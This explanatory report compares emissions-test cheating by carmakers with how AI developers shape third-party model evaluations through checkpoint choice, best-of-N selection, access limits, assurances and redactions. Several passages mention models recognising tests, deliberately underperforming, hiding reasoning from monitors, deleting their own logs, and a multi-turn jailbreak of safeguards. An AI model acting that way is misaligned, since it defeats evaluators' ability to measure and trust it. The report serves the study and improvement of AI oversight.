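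The EU added a test of nitrogen oxide emissions on public roads, using portable equipment. Carmakers must also declare any strategy that changes a car's emissions control in particular conditions, so failing to declare one is now a breach in itself. The first road limit for diesels was 168 milligrams per kilometre, compared with 80 in the laboratory. This was generous, but still far below the average road emissions of earlier diesels, which were about 800 for those built to the previous standard and 450 for early ones built to the current standard. The harder test led to lasting improvement. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had met the new limit, mostly because of better exhaust treatment.

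The road test does not cover temperatures below −7°C or aggressive driving, and the European Court of Auditors warns that manufacturers might optimise cars for the conditions it does cover. Some authorities therefore run additional tests. Britain's vehicle agency, the DVSA, also repeats road-test driving patterns in a laboratory at 0°C, according to its *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit*.

Regulation 2018/858, which took effect in September 2020, requires member states to check cars already on the market. It also allows the European Commission to review the work of national authorities, test cars itself, withdraw approvals and fine manufacturers. Independent groups may run their own tests, though the cost could deter them. The Commission previously had no direct powers of this kind. By early 2019, no member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules, although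 three had imposed fines under consumer or commercial law.

New cars must also carry a device that records their fuel use, which gives regulators data on ordinary driving from far more cars than any test programme could cover. Díaz and colleagues analysed records from about 8 million cars and found that real CO2 emissions of combustion cars, including hybrids that do not plug in, exceeded official values by 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those from 2023. The new procedure seems to have cut the gap to about half of its peak, but the gap then slowly began to grow again.

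### How carmakers responded to the new test

The change of test procedure briefly gave carmakers an incentive to report high CO2 emissions. The EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 baseline, which would be based on results from the new test. High results on the new test would therefore make a carmaker's later targets easier to meet, without affecting its current target, which still applied to results from the old test. Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* warned that companies planned to test cars under both procedures, aiming for a low result on the old one and a high result on the new.

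In July 2018 the Commission reported signs that this was happening. For 114 vehicles approved under the new procedure, manufacturers declared CO2 values that were on average about 4.5% higher than those measured in the test, and 15% higher in the most extreme case. Commission staff also found cars that had started the test with a depleted battery, the opposite of the old practice.

Suppose carmakers must cut emissions by 15% from a starting point. If a carmaker inflates its starting point by 4.5% and later declares its true values, its real emissions need to fall by only about 11%, because 1.045 × 0.85 = 0.888. If it inflates the starting point by 15%, a cut of just over 2% is enough.

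The high values alone do not prove a strategy, because a cautious manufacturer might declare more than it measured so that a slightly worse car from the production line would still pass a later check. The depleted batteries are harder to explain as caution. The European Commission responded by basing the starting point on measured values instead of declared ones and by tightening the test conditions. In a later rule, it also stated that nobody should exploit the test's tolerances to obtain a different result.

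The largest remaining gap between official and real emissions is for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel. Their official value assumes that people drive much more of the distance on electricity than they do in practice. Díaz and colleagues found that real emissions exceeded official ones by 265% for plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 and by 401% for those registered in 2023. For 2024, real emissions averaged 145 grams per kilometre, compared with an official 24, according to an analysis by Transport & Environment reported in The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The EU plans to correct the assumption further in 2027, but carmakers want it to cancel the correction.

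A carmaker can benefit from this by selling more of the cars that the formula favours, without tampering with a test. Between 2018 and 2023, official average emissions of new cars, excluding zero-emission ones, fell by 16%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that their real emissions fell by only 1%.

### Where the comparison with AI models holds and where it fails

AI evaluations resemble the old type-approval system. The developer supplies the model to be tested, knows roughly what the evaluator will measure, and may submit a version that differs from the one it releases. It also provides some of the inputs, such as benchmark scores or set-up instructions. An evaluator who relies on these is like a laboratory that sets its rollers with the carmaker's road-load figures, and can get a misleading result even after carrying out every step correctly.

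Language models can recognise tests, as Volkswagen's software did, even if no one programmed them to. The absence of a deliberate defeat device is therefore less reassuring in a model than in a car.

However, AI has no fixed test like the NEDC. Evaluators write new tasks as models improve, so a developer cannot spend 20 years adapting its products to one published cycle. But outsiders also cannot build up a record like the ICCT's, which depends on official and real values in the same unit over many years. Fuel use can be measured in ordinary driving, but there is no agreed equivalent for how often a model deceives its users or how much it would help someone plan an attack.

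AI also lacks the legal limits that made the Volkswagen case so clear. The EPA could say that a car emitted up to 40 times the amount the law allowed. AI developers mostly write their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, often in words that leave room for judgement. If a developer gave an evaluator an unusually weak version of a model, an outsider might show that the result was misleading, but would have no legal limit to compare it with.

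Researchers could also rent a Volkswagen and drive it wherever they liked. A closed AI model stays on the developer's computers, so researchers can retest it after release only through a service the developer controls.

AI rules could create a problem similar to the one with inflated CO2 values. If a law required extra safeguards whenever a new model scored much higher than its predecessor on a test of hacking ability, a developer would benefit from a high score for the older model and might put unusual effort into getting it. Evaluators normally worry that developers will make a model look less capable than it is, but under such a rule they would also have to watch for exaggerated scores.

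## Which version of an AI model the evaluators receive

AI developers choose which version of a model an outside evaluator receives. They choose the checkpoint, but also other things that affect the model's behaviour: its safeguards, its system prompt, the tools it can use and how much text it may write before it has to answer. If any of these differ from what the public gets, the model can look more or less dangerous than it is in ordinary use. Many of these differences have innocent causes.

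### Earlier checkpoints

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. METR contributed an evaluation of an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released, according to a passage from the card that miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who starts early gets an unfinished version.

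Testing an earlier checkpoint usually understates the final model's dangerous skills, because later training tends to add skill. In a refusal test, however, an earlier checkpoint can make the final model look less safe than it is, if the developer had not finished teaching the checkpoint what to refuse.

OpenAI tested both a near-final checkpoint of its o1 model and a version it released in December 2024. According to *Scope of testing*, a copy of part of the o1 system card, the later versions were better at following instructions and formats, and OpenAI decided that the earlier results still applied. That conclusion is reasonable for a test of knowledge but less certain for long computer tasks, where a model can fail by putting a correct answer in the wrong file.

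If a model's scores fall sharply from earlier checkpoints to later ones, it may have learned to hide a skill. An evaluator with only the final checkpoint would not see the fall. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained checkpoints, the final checkpoint, and a version that does not refuse requests, and had another Claude model grade them for signs of deliberate underperformance. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, staff also looked at cases where scores fell sharply from one checkpoint to a later one.

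### Safeguards on or off

A model's refusals can hide its skills, so an evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers had published about their own tests. Some had tested a helpful-only version. Others mentioned no such version, or reported no tests of dangerous capabilities.

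The "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR received presumably had fewer safeguards. An evaluator who has both that version and the final checkpoint can measure the model's capabilities and how much of them ordinary users can access.

Safeguards can also change after the evaluator has finished. After the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI's testers found that this configuration blocked all the serious attacks they had verified. The fix probably made the model safer, but the outside evidence was about the earlier version.

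Evaluators may have to take the developer's word about what it has done to a model. Before METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured the evaluators that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. METR did not verify this and assumed it was true for its assessment.

### Tools, computing budgets and later updates

A model carries out long tasks through a harness, the software that gives it tools, stores its notes and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed its earlier work so the model could keep track of it. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would underestimate the risk.

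The developer's own harness is not always the strongest. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's standard harness, but its preliminary estimate with OpenAI's Codex harness was less than an hour, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do should therefore try more than one harness.

A small computing budget also makes a model look less capable. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (fragments of words) on each attempt. Its performance improved only modestly after the first 5 million, so a larger budget would probably not have helped much. In the UK hacking evaluation, scores were still rising at the largest budget, so the result was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

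| How the tested version differs from the released one | Effect on a test of dangerous skills | Effect on a test of safeguards or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Risk usually looks smaller | Either way; larger if refusal training is unfinished |
| Stricter safeguards | Smaller | Smaller |
| Safeguards removed | Larger than for ordinary users, but closer to the model's full ability | Larger |
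| More cautious system prompt | Smaller | Smaller |
| Fewer tools or a weaker harness | Smaller | Usually smaller, because the model can do less |
| Less computing per answer | Smaller | Either way |
| Developer updates the model after the test | Smaller, if the update adds skill | Either way |

Most of these differences make dangerous skills look weaker. A developer can therefore get a reassuring result without intending to, because the evaluator tested an early version with a modest budget and few tools. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards and budget, which would at least let readers see the differences.

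### The best of many versions

Developers often finish training with several candidate versions of a model that are similar in quality. If a developer tests them all and reports only the best score, that score will tend to be too high, even if the candidates are identical, because every test involves some luck.

Take N equally good versions whose scores vary independently around the same average, following a bell curve. The chance that every one of them scores below a given level is

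P(best score < x) = Φ(x)^N

where x is the number of standard deviations above average and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. About 93.3% of single scores fall below 1.5 standard deviations. For all ten of ten versions to do so, the chance is 0.933^10, or about 50%. The average position of the best score rises with N, but more and more slowly:

| Number of equally good versions | Average lead of the best score, in standard deviations |
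|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.2 |

If luck moves a typical score by 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical versions will be about 20 points too high. The effect is smaller when all the versions answer the same questions, because some of the luck then affects all their scores in the same way.

A developer could also report the lowest score of several versions to make a model look less dangerous. If ten versions would each solve half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, each version's score on a test of 50 such tasks would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the lowest of the ten scores would average about 39%.

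An outside evaluator can correct for this luck by testing the chosen version on new tasks, where its expected score is 50% again. New tasks do not help if the versions really differ in skill and the developer hands over the weakest but releases a stronger one.

The top version's lead is usually part luck and part real quality. If luck and true quality each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of 27 versions will score about 28 points above the mean. On average, half of that lead would remain in a second test.

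### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of a developer showing testers a different model involves a public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where the developer's aim was to look good rather than safe. Users of the website ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons.

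LMSYS, the group behind the site, let developers test unreleased models there without showing users the models' names (LMSYS, 2024). Each developer received the result privately and could withdraw the model.

In April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place Arena score of 1417. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The programmer Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, at first took it to be the released model's score, then noticed the attribution.

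The site published more than 2,000 of the special version's comparisons. In them, the model wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The version that people could download came 32nd when the site tested it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

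Meta defended itself by saying that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade a customised model and that Meta had put "Experimental" in its name. But Meta did not explain that the score didn't apply to the model it released to the public. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

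Meta mainly suffered damage to its reputation. When it launched its Muse Spark model a year later, Fortune (2026) reminded readers of the manipulation and made its praise conditional on independent tests.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), published a few weeks after the Llama 4 release, reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to that release. Google had tested ten in the first three months of the year. Meta's total was 43 when the site's separate leaderboard for images was included. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

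To see how much private testing could help, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The organisers' rebuttal, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, points out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer who picks the best of many scores is exploiting that noise.

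The two sides disagreed more about the size of the effect. The summary of Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and this gain would shrink as new votes came in.

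The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. By this rough estimate, the best of 27 such copies would gain about 20 points from luck, and less if each received more votes. A 20-point gain is enough to pass several models on a crowded leaderboard, but it raises the expected share of wins against an equal opponent only from 50% to 53%. A gain of 100 points would require real differences between the versions.

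LMArena wants developers to find real differences between versions, since it thinks a good benchmark should help them identify their best model. That argument holds if the developer then releases the winning version, but Meta did not release the version it advertised. Nobody has published the scores of Meta's 27 private versions, so outsiders cannot tell how much testing them helped.

Private testing also gave developers more of users' questions. Cohere collected more than three times as many questions when it went from one version on the site to three. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part. LMArena had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025.

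### What the leaderboard changed

The site, now called Arena, has adopted some of the remedies. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score from votes cast before a model's release is now preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The new votes remove the part of a best-of-N score that was due to luck.

A developer that wants a score when it announces a model, before the full public release, must confirm in writing that the version Arena tests is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. The rule would have covered a case like Llama 4, though Arena still has to discover the difference.

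Developers may still test many versions privately, and only they receive the results. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting developers to perhaps three versions at a time. Without the unpublished scores, a reader cannot tell whether a model was a developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

### Which kinds of cherry-picking an auditor could discover

Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ask in *Adversarial Multiplicity* how much an auditor would have to see to discover that a developer had picked a convenient model. They study models that use tables of data to predict outcomes, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Many models can be almost equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual people, so a developer can choose the one whose predictions it prefers.

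In soft manipulation, the developer trains many models in defensible ways and keeps the most convenient one. In hard manipulation, the developer trains a model normally and then edits its parameters to change a particular answer. If the model has enough parameters, the developer can reverse its decision about one person without changing any other tested prediction.

| What the auditor receives | Does it reveal hard manipulation? | Does it reveal soft manipulation? |
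|---|---|---|
| Documents and the model's outputs | No | No |
| The above, plus freedom to ask the model questions | No | No |
| The above, plus training data and code | Yes | No |
| The above, plus a search plan registered in advance | Yes | Yes |

If fear of penalties keeps developers from lying outright in their documents, evaluators can use the training data and code to detect an edited model, because rerunning the code produces a different model from the one submitted. They can't detect a cherry-picked model this way, because rerunning its code produces exactly the model the developer submitted, with no trace of the rejected ones.

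With pre-registration, the developer commits to a plan before seeing any results. For example, it might commit to training 30 models with certain settings and keeping the most accurate. An auditor can repeat that search and check that it produces the submitted model. If the developer had instead trained 450 models and kept a convenient one, the registered search would probably select a different model.

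Soft manipulation was quite powerful in experiments by Chou and colleagues, even though they allowed only models whose error was within 1% of a normally chosen model's. For 12.8% of applicants in an American home-loan dataset, and 48.5% in a small German credit dataset, at least one such model reversed the decision. Requiring good results on several measures of accuracy and fairness reduced these shares to 9.3% and 35.0%. The researchers also reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, and found no sector that required pre-registration.

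The study did not include frontier language models, and retraining one to check a search plan would be far too expensive. The table still applies to the choice of a checkpoint. An evaluator with unlimited queries and access to a model's code cannot tell from these that the developer rejected nine others. A rule fixed in advance, such as handing over the most recent checkpoint on a certain date, would be easy to check against the training records. Chou and colleagues also recommend that companies keep dated versions of models in use, so that a dispute about an old decision concerns the model that made it, not a newer one.

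### Comparing answers from the tested and released models

The simplest way to check whether two models match is to send both the same requests. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so the comparison has to be statistical. If the tested version gives harmful help in 2% of cases and the public version in 4%, an evaluator needs to send each about 1,100 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

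Comparing a model's answers with those of the tested version costs little, but the developer must keep the tested version available. The comparison can also raise false alarms, because harmless updates change a model's answers too. If the versions differ only on a rare subject, the evaluator will miss the difference unless it asks about that subject.

The check fails if the developer recognises the evaluator's questions and answers them with a different model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer that sometimes replaced a model's real response with its response to a different input. They trained detectors on 1,500 small models and varied the information the detectors received. Access to the models' internal calculations helped more than extra questions or a larger detector, and access to the earliest stages helped most.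 If this carries over to large language models, an evaluator who sees only answers will have trouble catching substituted ones.

### Cryptographic commitments and secure hardware

A developer can commit to a model by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the file that holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and the hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. An evaluator could record the hash during testing and later ask for the hash of the model in use to compare the two. Calculating a hash takes little computation, even for a very large file.

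But a matching hash shows only that the developer still has the same file, which may not be the model that answers the public. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular answer came from the committed weights, without revealing them. According to Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, such methods give strong guarantees but need the developer's active cooperation and can require a lot of extra computing.

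Another method uses secure hardware, in which a protected part of a chip runs the model and signs a statement of which software and weights it loaded. A user can compare these with the ones the evaluator tested. This requires the evaluator to trust the chip's manufacturer and the developer to run its service on suitable machines.

None of these methods covers a system prompt or an outside filter unless the commitment includes it. They also can't detect best-of-N selection, because a cherry-picked model still has a valid hash.

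### An audit that hides its questions

Godinot and colleagues examine what happens when a company changes its answers because it can see what the auditor is asking. They cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer fraudulent advertisements than they would have otherwise.

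In this design, the auditor and the company first agree on a long list of questions. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so it cannot change them later. The auditor then looks up the answers to a random selection of the questions using private information retrieval, which lets someone read a database entry without the database's owner learning which one.

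A dishonest company can still falsify answers across the whole list, so the auditor includes a few control questions for which it already knows the model's real answers, for instance from using the public service. The auditor catches the company if it falsifies any of those answers. The calculations assume an 80% chance that the company fails to recognise a control question.

Retrieval is fast. Looking up an answer took about 0.12 seconds in a one-gibibyte database and 3.6 seconds in an eight-gibibyte one. The larger burden is answering every question on the list, which the company must do for perhaps 2,000 questions instead of 400.

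Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance that the auditor would catch a company that hid half of the difference in how its model treated two groups. With 50 control questions and a model that predicts whether defendants will be rearrested, the chance rose from 68% in an ordinary audit to 90% when the company could not see the selection. In a hate speech dataset where one group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because a few false answers were enough to hide the difference.

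Some of this advantage depends on how cautious the company is. In the rearrest example, a company that knows the 1,389 audit questions has to falsify 39 answers. If it sees only the full list of 2,778, the calculation assumes that it falsifies 156 to be fairly sure of passing. A company willing to accept even odds of passing could falsify about 78. That is 2.8% of the answers, the same share as in the ordinary audit, so its chance of being caught through the control questions would be no higher.

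The design would suit a test of whether a language model refuses single harmful requests, because the evaluator can write these in advance. The control questions would need some adjustment, since a language model may legitimately give two different answers to the same question. The design would not work for long tasks in which each step depends on what the model did before, as in most tests of hacking or AI research, because nobody can list those steps in advance.

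## Negotiating the scope, access and publication terms of an evaluation

During scoping, a developer and an evaluator settle other terms besides the version of the model. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who grant access to non-public information usually do so through a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees. If the contract kept the evaluator from seeing things that would have worried readers, even a fully accurate report can reassure them too much.

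### Which risks the evaluator examines

HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. In January 2021 it publicised an outside audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing. HireVue said the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and pointed out that it covered only one use of the software, a set of tests for people early in their careers. It did not cover facial analysis or predictions of employees' performance, which had drawn most of the criticism. The audit may have been right about the tests it examined, but a job applicant who read only the announcement would probably have thought the audit covered the whole product.

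Reviews of AI developers can be equally narrow. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines only one section of that report. METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR notes in a footnote that it did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. A journalist could easily make the mistake of reporting that METR had endorsed the whole risk report.

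A fixed scope can also keep evaluators from following up on unexpected findings. If an evaluator hired to measure hacking skill notices that the model deletes its own logs, the contract may not allow the evaluator to investigate. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge and to set their own criteria, instead of only checking against those the company has chosen.

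### Whose methods the evaluator uses

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which an outsider checks the developer's own tests and reasoning, from robustness assessments, in which the outsider applies its own methods. The forum suggests that a confirmatory assessment may be enough for models far from a danger threshold.

A confirmatory review can expose a bad test, but it is unlikely to reveal a danger the developer never tested for. It also depends on documents. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these describe how a system is meant to work, which may not match how it works in practice.

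METR's review of the research section was mostly confirmatory but still critical. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 such answers would be consistent with a risk of either 1% or 40%.

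Three employees first said that this was likely, and two said that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also worried that contacting only the people who gave alarming answers could push them towards less alarming ones, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard.

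METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own measurements and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated a field of research. The freedom to use outside evidence therefore made METR's verdict more reassuring and gave readers a better reason to believe it.

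The choice of methods matters just as much in tests of safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards with software it built using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The software carried a successful trick from one step of a conversation to the next. If a contract had allowed the testers only to type single questions into a chat window, they might truthfully have reported that no attack worked reliably. OpenAI warns that tests with simple prompts support only a narrow claim about safeguards.

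### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. AL1 is built on black-box access, which lets the evaluator send the model requests and read its answers and reasoning. AL2 adds grey-box access, a partial view of how the model reaches an answer, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. AL3 adds white-box access to all the model's internal calculations. The paper also sets out what the developer should disclose at each level.

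| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including earlier checkpoints and versions without refusals or filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform, assertions about internal tests | Whether there are obvious dangerous skills or weaknesses |
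| AL2 | The above, plus retrain it on chosen examples and see word probabilities and filter responses | The above, plus tool settings and the methods behind internal tests | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how safeguards hold up against targeted attacks |
| AL3 | The above, plus inspect and alter its internal calculations and test its filters separately | The above, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | The most accurate estimate, including of hidden skills, and whether the developer's own results hold up |

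Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average. An evaluator with AL1 access who asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and could truthfully report finding nothing. An evaluator with AL2 access could calculate the answer's probability from the model's word probabilities, but only if they already knew roughly what the answer would contain.

Retraining can reveal skills that a model has but does not show. If a model fails a biology test but passes after retraining on a few hundred worked examples, it probably had most of the knowledge already. An evaluator who cannot retrain the model would report only the failure.

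Charnock and colleagues think that neither information nor access to the model can fully replace the other. For instance, backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, are very hard to find by asking questions, even with a complete description of the training data.

They match the three levels to wording in the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access and accepts best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They read AL1 as the code's minimum and consider AL2 feasible for frontier developers now. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public information, so they may have missed confidential arrangements.

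METR's access to the GPT-5.6 Sol model itself in June 2026 looks like AL1, because METR's published list of what OpenAI provided does not mention retraining, word probabilities or internal calculations.

### Written assurances from the developer

Evaluators need some facts that they cannot learn by testing the model. If a developer had trained a model to hide a skill, the test scores would be too low. If the developer had rewarded the model for keeping bad intentions out of its written reasoning, someone reading that reasoning would find nothing suspicious.

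When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for the company to confirm. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements and its automated review of the model's reasoning were not misleading. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

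The conclusion about GPT-5 therefore rested on both METR's tests and OpenAI's assurances. Readers could examine those assurances only in part. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the public report left out details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI, but that none of these omissions affected the conclusions or the tone.

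METR used a similar checklist when it reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, which concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) prints the questions but not the answers. It asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant skill;
- the reasoning METR read was the original text, and Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or sabotage in it;
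- no version of the model had deliberately underperformed at any point in training;
- METR's access was good enough to get about the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.

A developer's answers to an evaluator can be honest but wrong. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because one of Anthropic's main arguments was that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If METR had been entitled to written answers but not to follow-up questions, the error might have gone into both documents.

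An evaluator who relies on a long checklist of assurances is also making a fairly large assumption. If each of ten assurances has an independent 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 82%. Not every error would change the conclusion, so the evaluator should say which assurances the conclusion depends on most.

### Interviews with staff

METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with the company's answers.

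One interview that agrees with a company's answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose the answer is wrong and one in five of the relevant employees knows it. A randomly chosen interviewee, even a completely frank one, has a 20% chance of exposing the error. With five interviewees, the chance rises to 67%. Volunteers could be more or less likely to expose it than randomly chosen employees, since people with concerns may be especially keen to speak or especially afraid to.

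An agreement that let the developer pick the interviewees or put a manager in the room would lower these chances further. The evaluator could still write that it had interviewed staff and found no inconsistencies.

### Who pays, and who chooses the evaluator

Companies have long chosen and paid their own financial auditors, the same arrangement that worries critics of AI evaluation. Gibbins, Salterio and Webb (2001), in *Evidence About Auditor–Client Management Negotiation*, surveyed 93 experienced audit partners about disputes with clients over how to report something in the accounts. Most had negotiated such issues with at least half of their clients. The published accounts show investors the agreed figure but not that it was negotiated.

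Precise rules can weaken an auditor's position. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, collected 515 examples of managers trying to make their results look better. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers had arranged a transaction to fit the letter of a precise rule. An AI developer could similarly benefit from a very precise contract. If the contract defines a dangerous answer as one that contains a complete set of instructions, a model that provides all but one step would pass.

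The best evidence that payment and selection affect what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. About half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team then repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

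Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not. The plants they audited also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Pollution readings are also much easier to repeat than judgements about whether a model schemes. And Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model for loss of control.

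An evaluator that takes no fee from a developer still depends on it for access. METR will not even accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it needs the developers' permission to see unreleased models. A company that disliked one report could decline to take part in the next. METR has still criticised Anthropic in public, for example in its review of the employee survey. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

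### Confidentiality and redactions

Confidentiality terms can affect what readers learn even when the evaluator itself has seen everything. Anthropic gave METR both the full text of its 2025 sabotage report and the version it planned to publish, and asked for public comment on the difference. METR judged the redactions by four criteria:

- scope: what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
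- justification: did METR agree with Anthropic's public reasons for removing it?
- balance: did the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in openness?
- materiality: did the missing text bear on any of METR's disagreements with the report?

Readers most need an outsider to answer the last question. A company could black out ten pages of engineering detail without affecting the argument, or remove a single number that the whole argument depends on.

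METR found the 2025 redactions reasonable. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data, trained its models and changed them between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction in place, so readers could tell that nothing else was missing. At METR's suggestion, it also summarized the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model.

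METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines five redacted passages in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. On balance it supports all five redactions, but it corrects some of the labels. Anthropic had marked four passages as intellectual property, and METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

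This kind of check covers only text that was originally in the report. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about Opus 4.6, and METR did not assess whether the answers belonged in the public report. The later section on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to judge, yet it relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and the employee survey. A developer can therefore truthfully say it redacted nothing while withholding most of the evidence.

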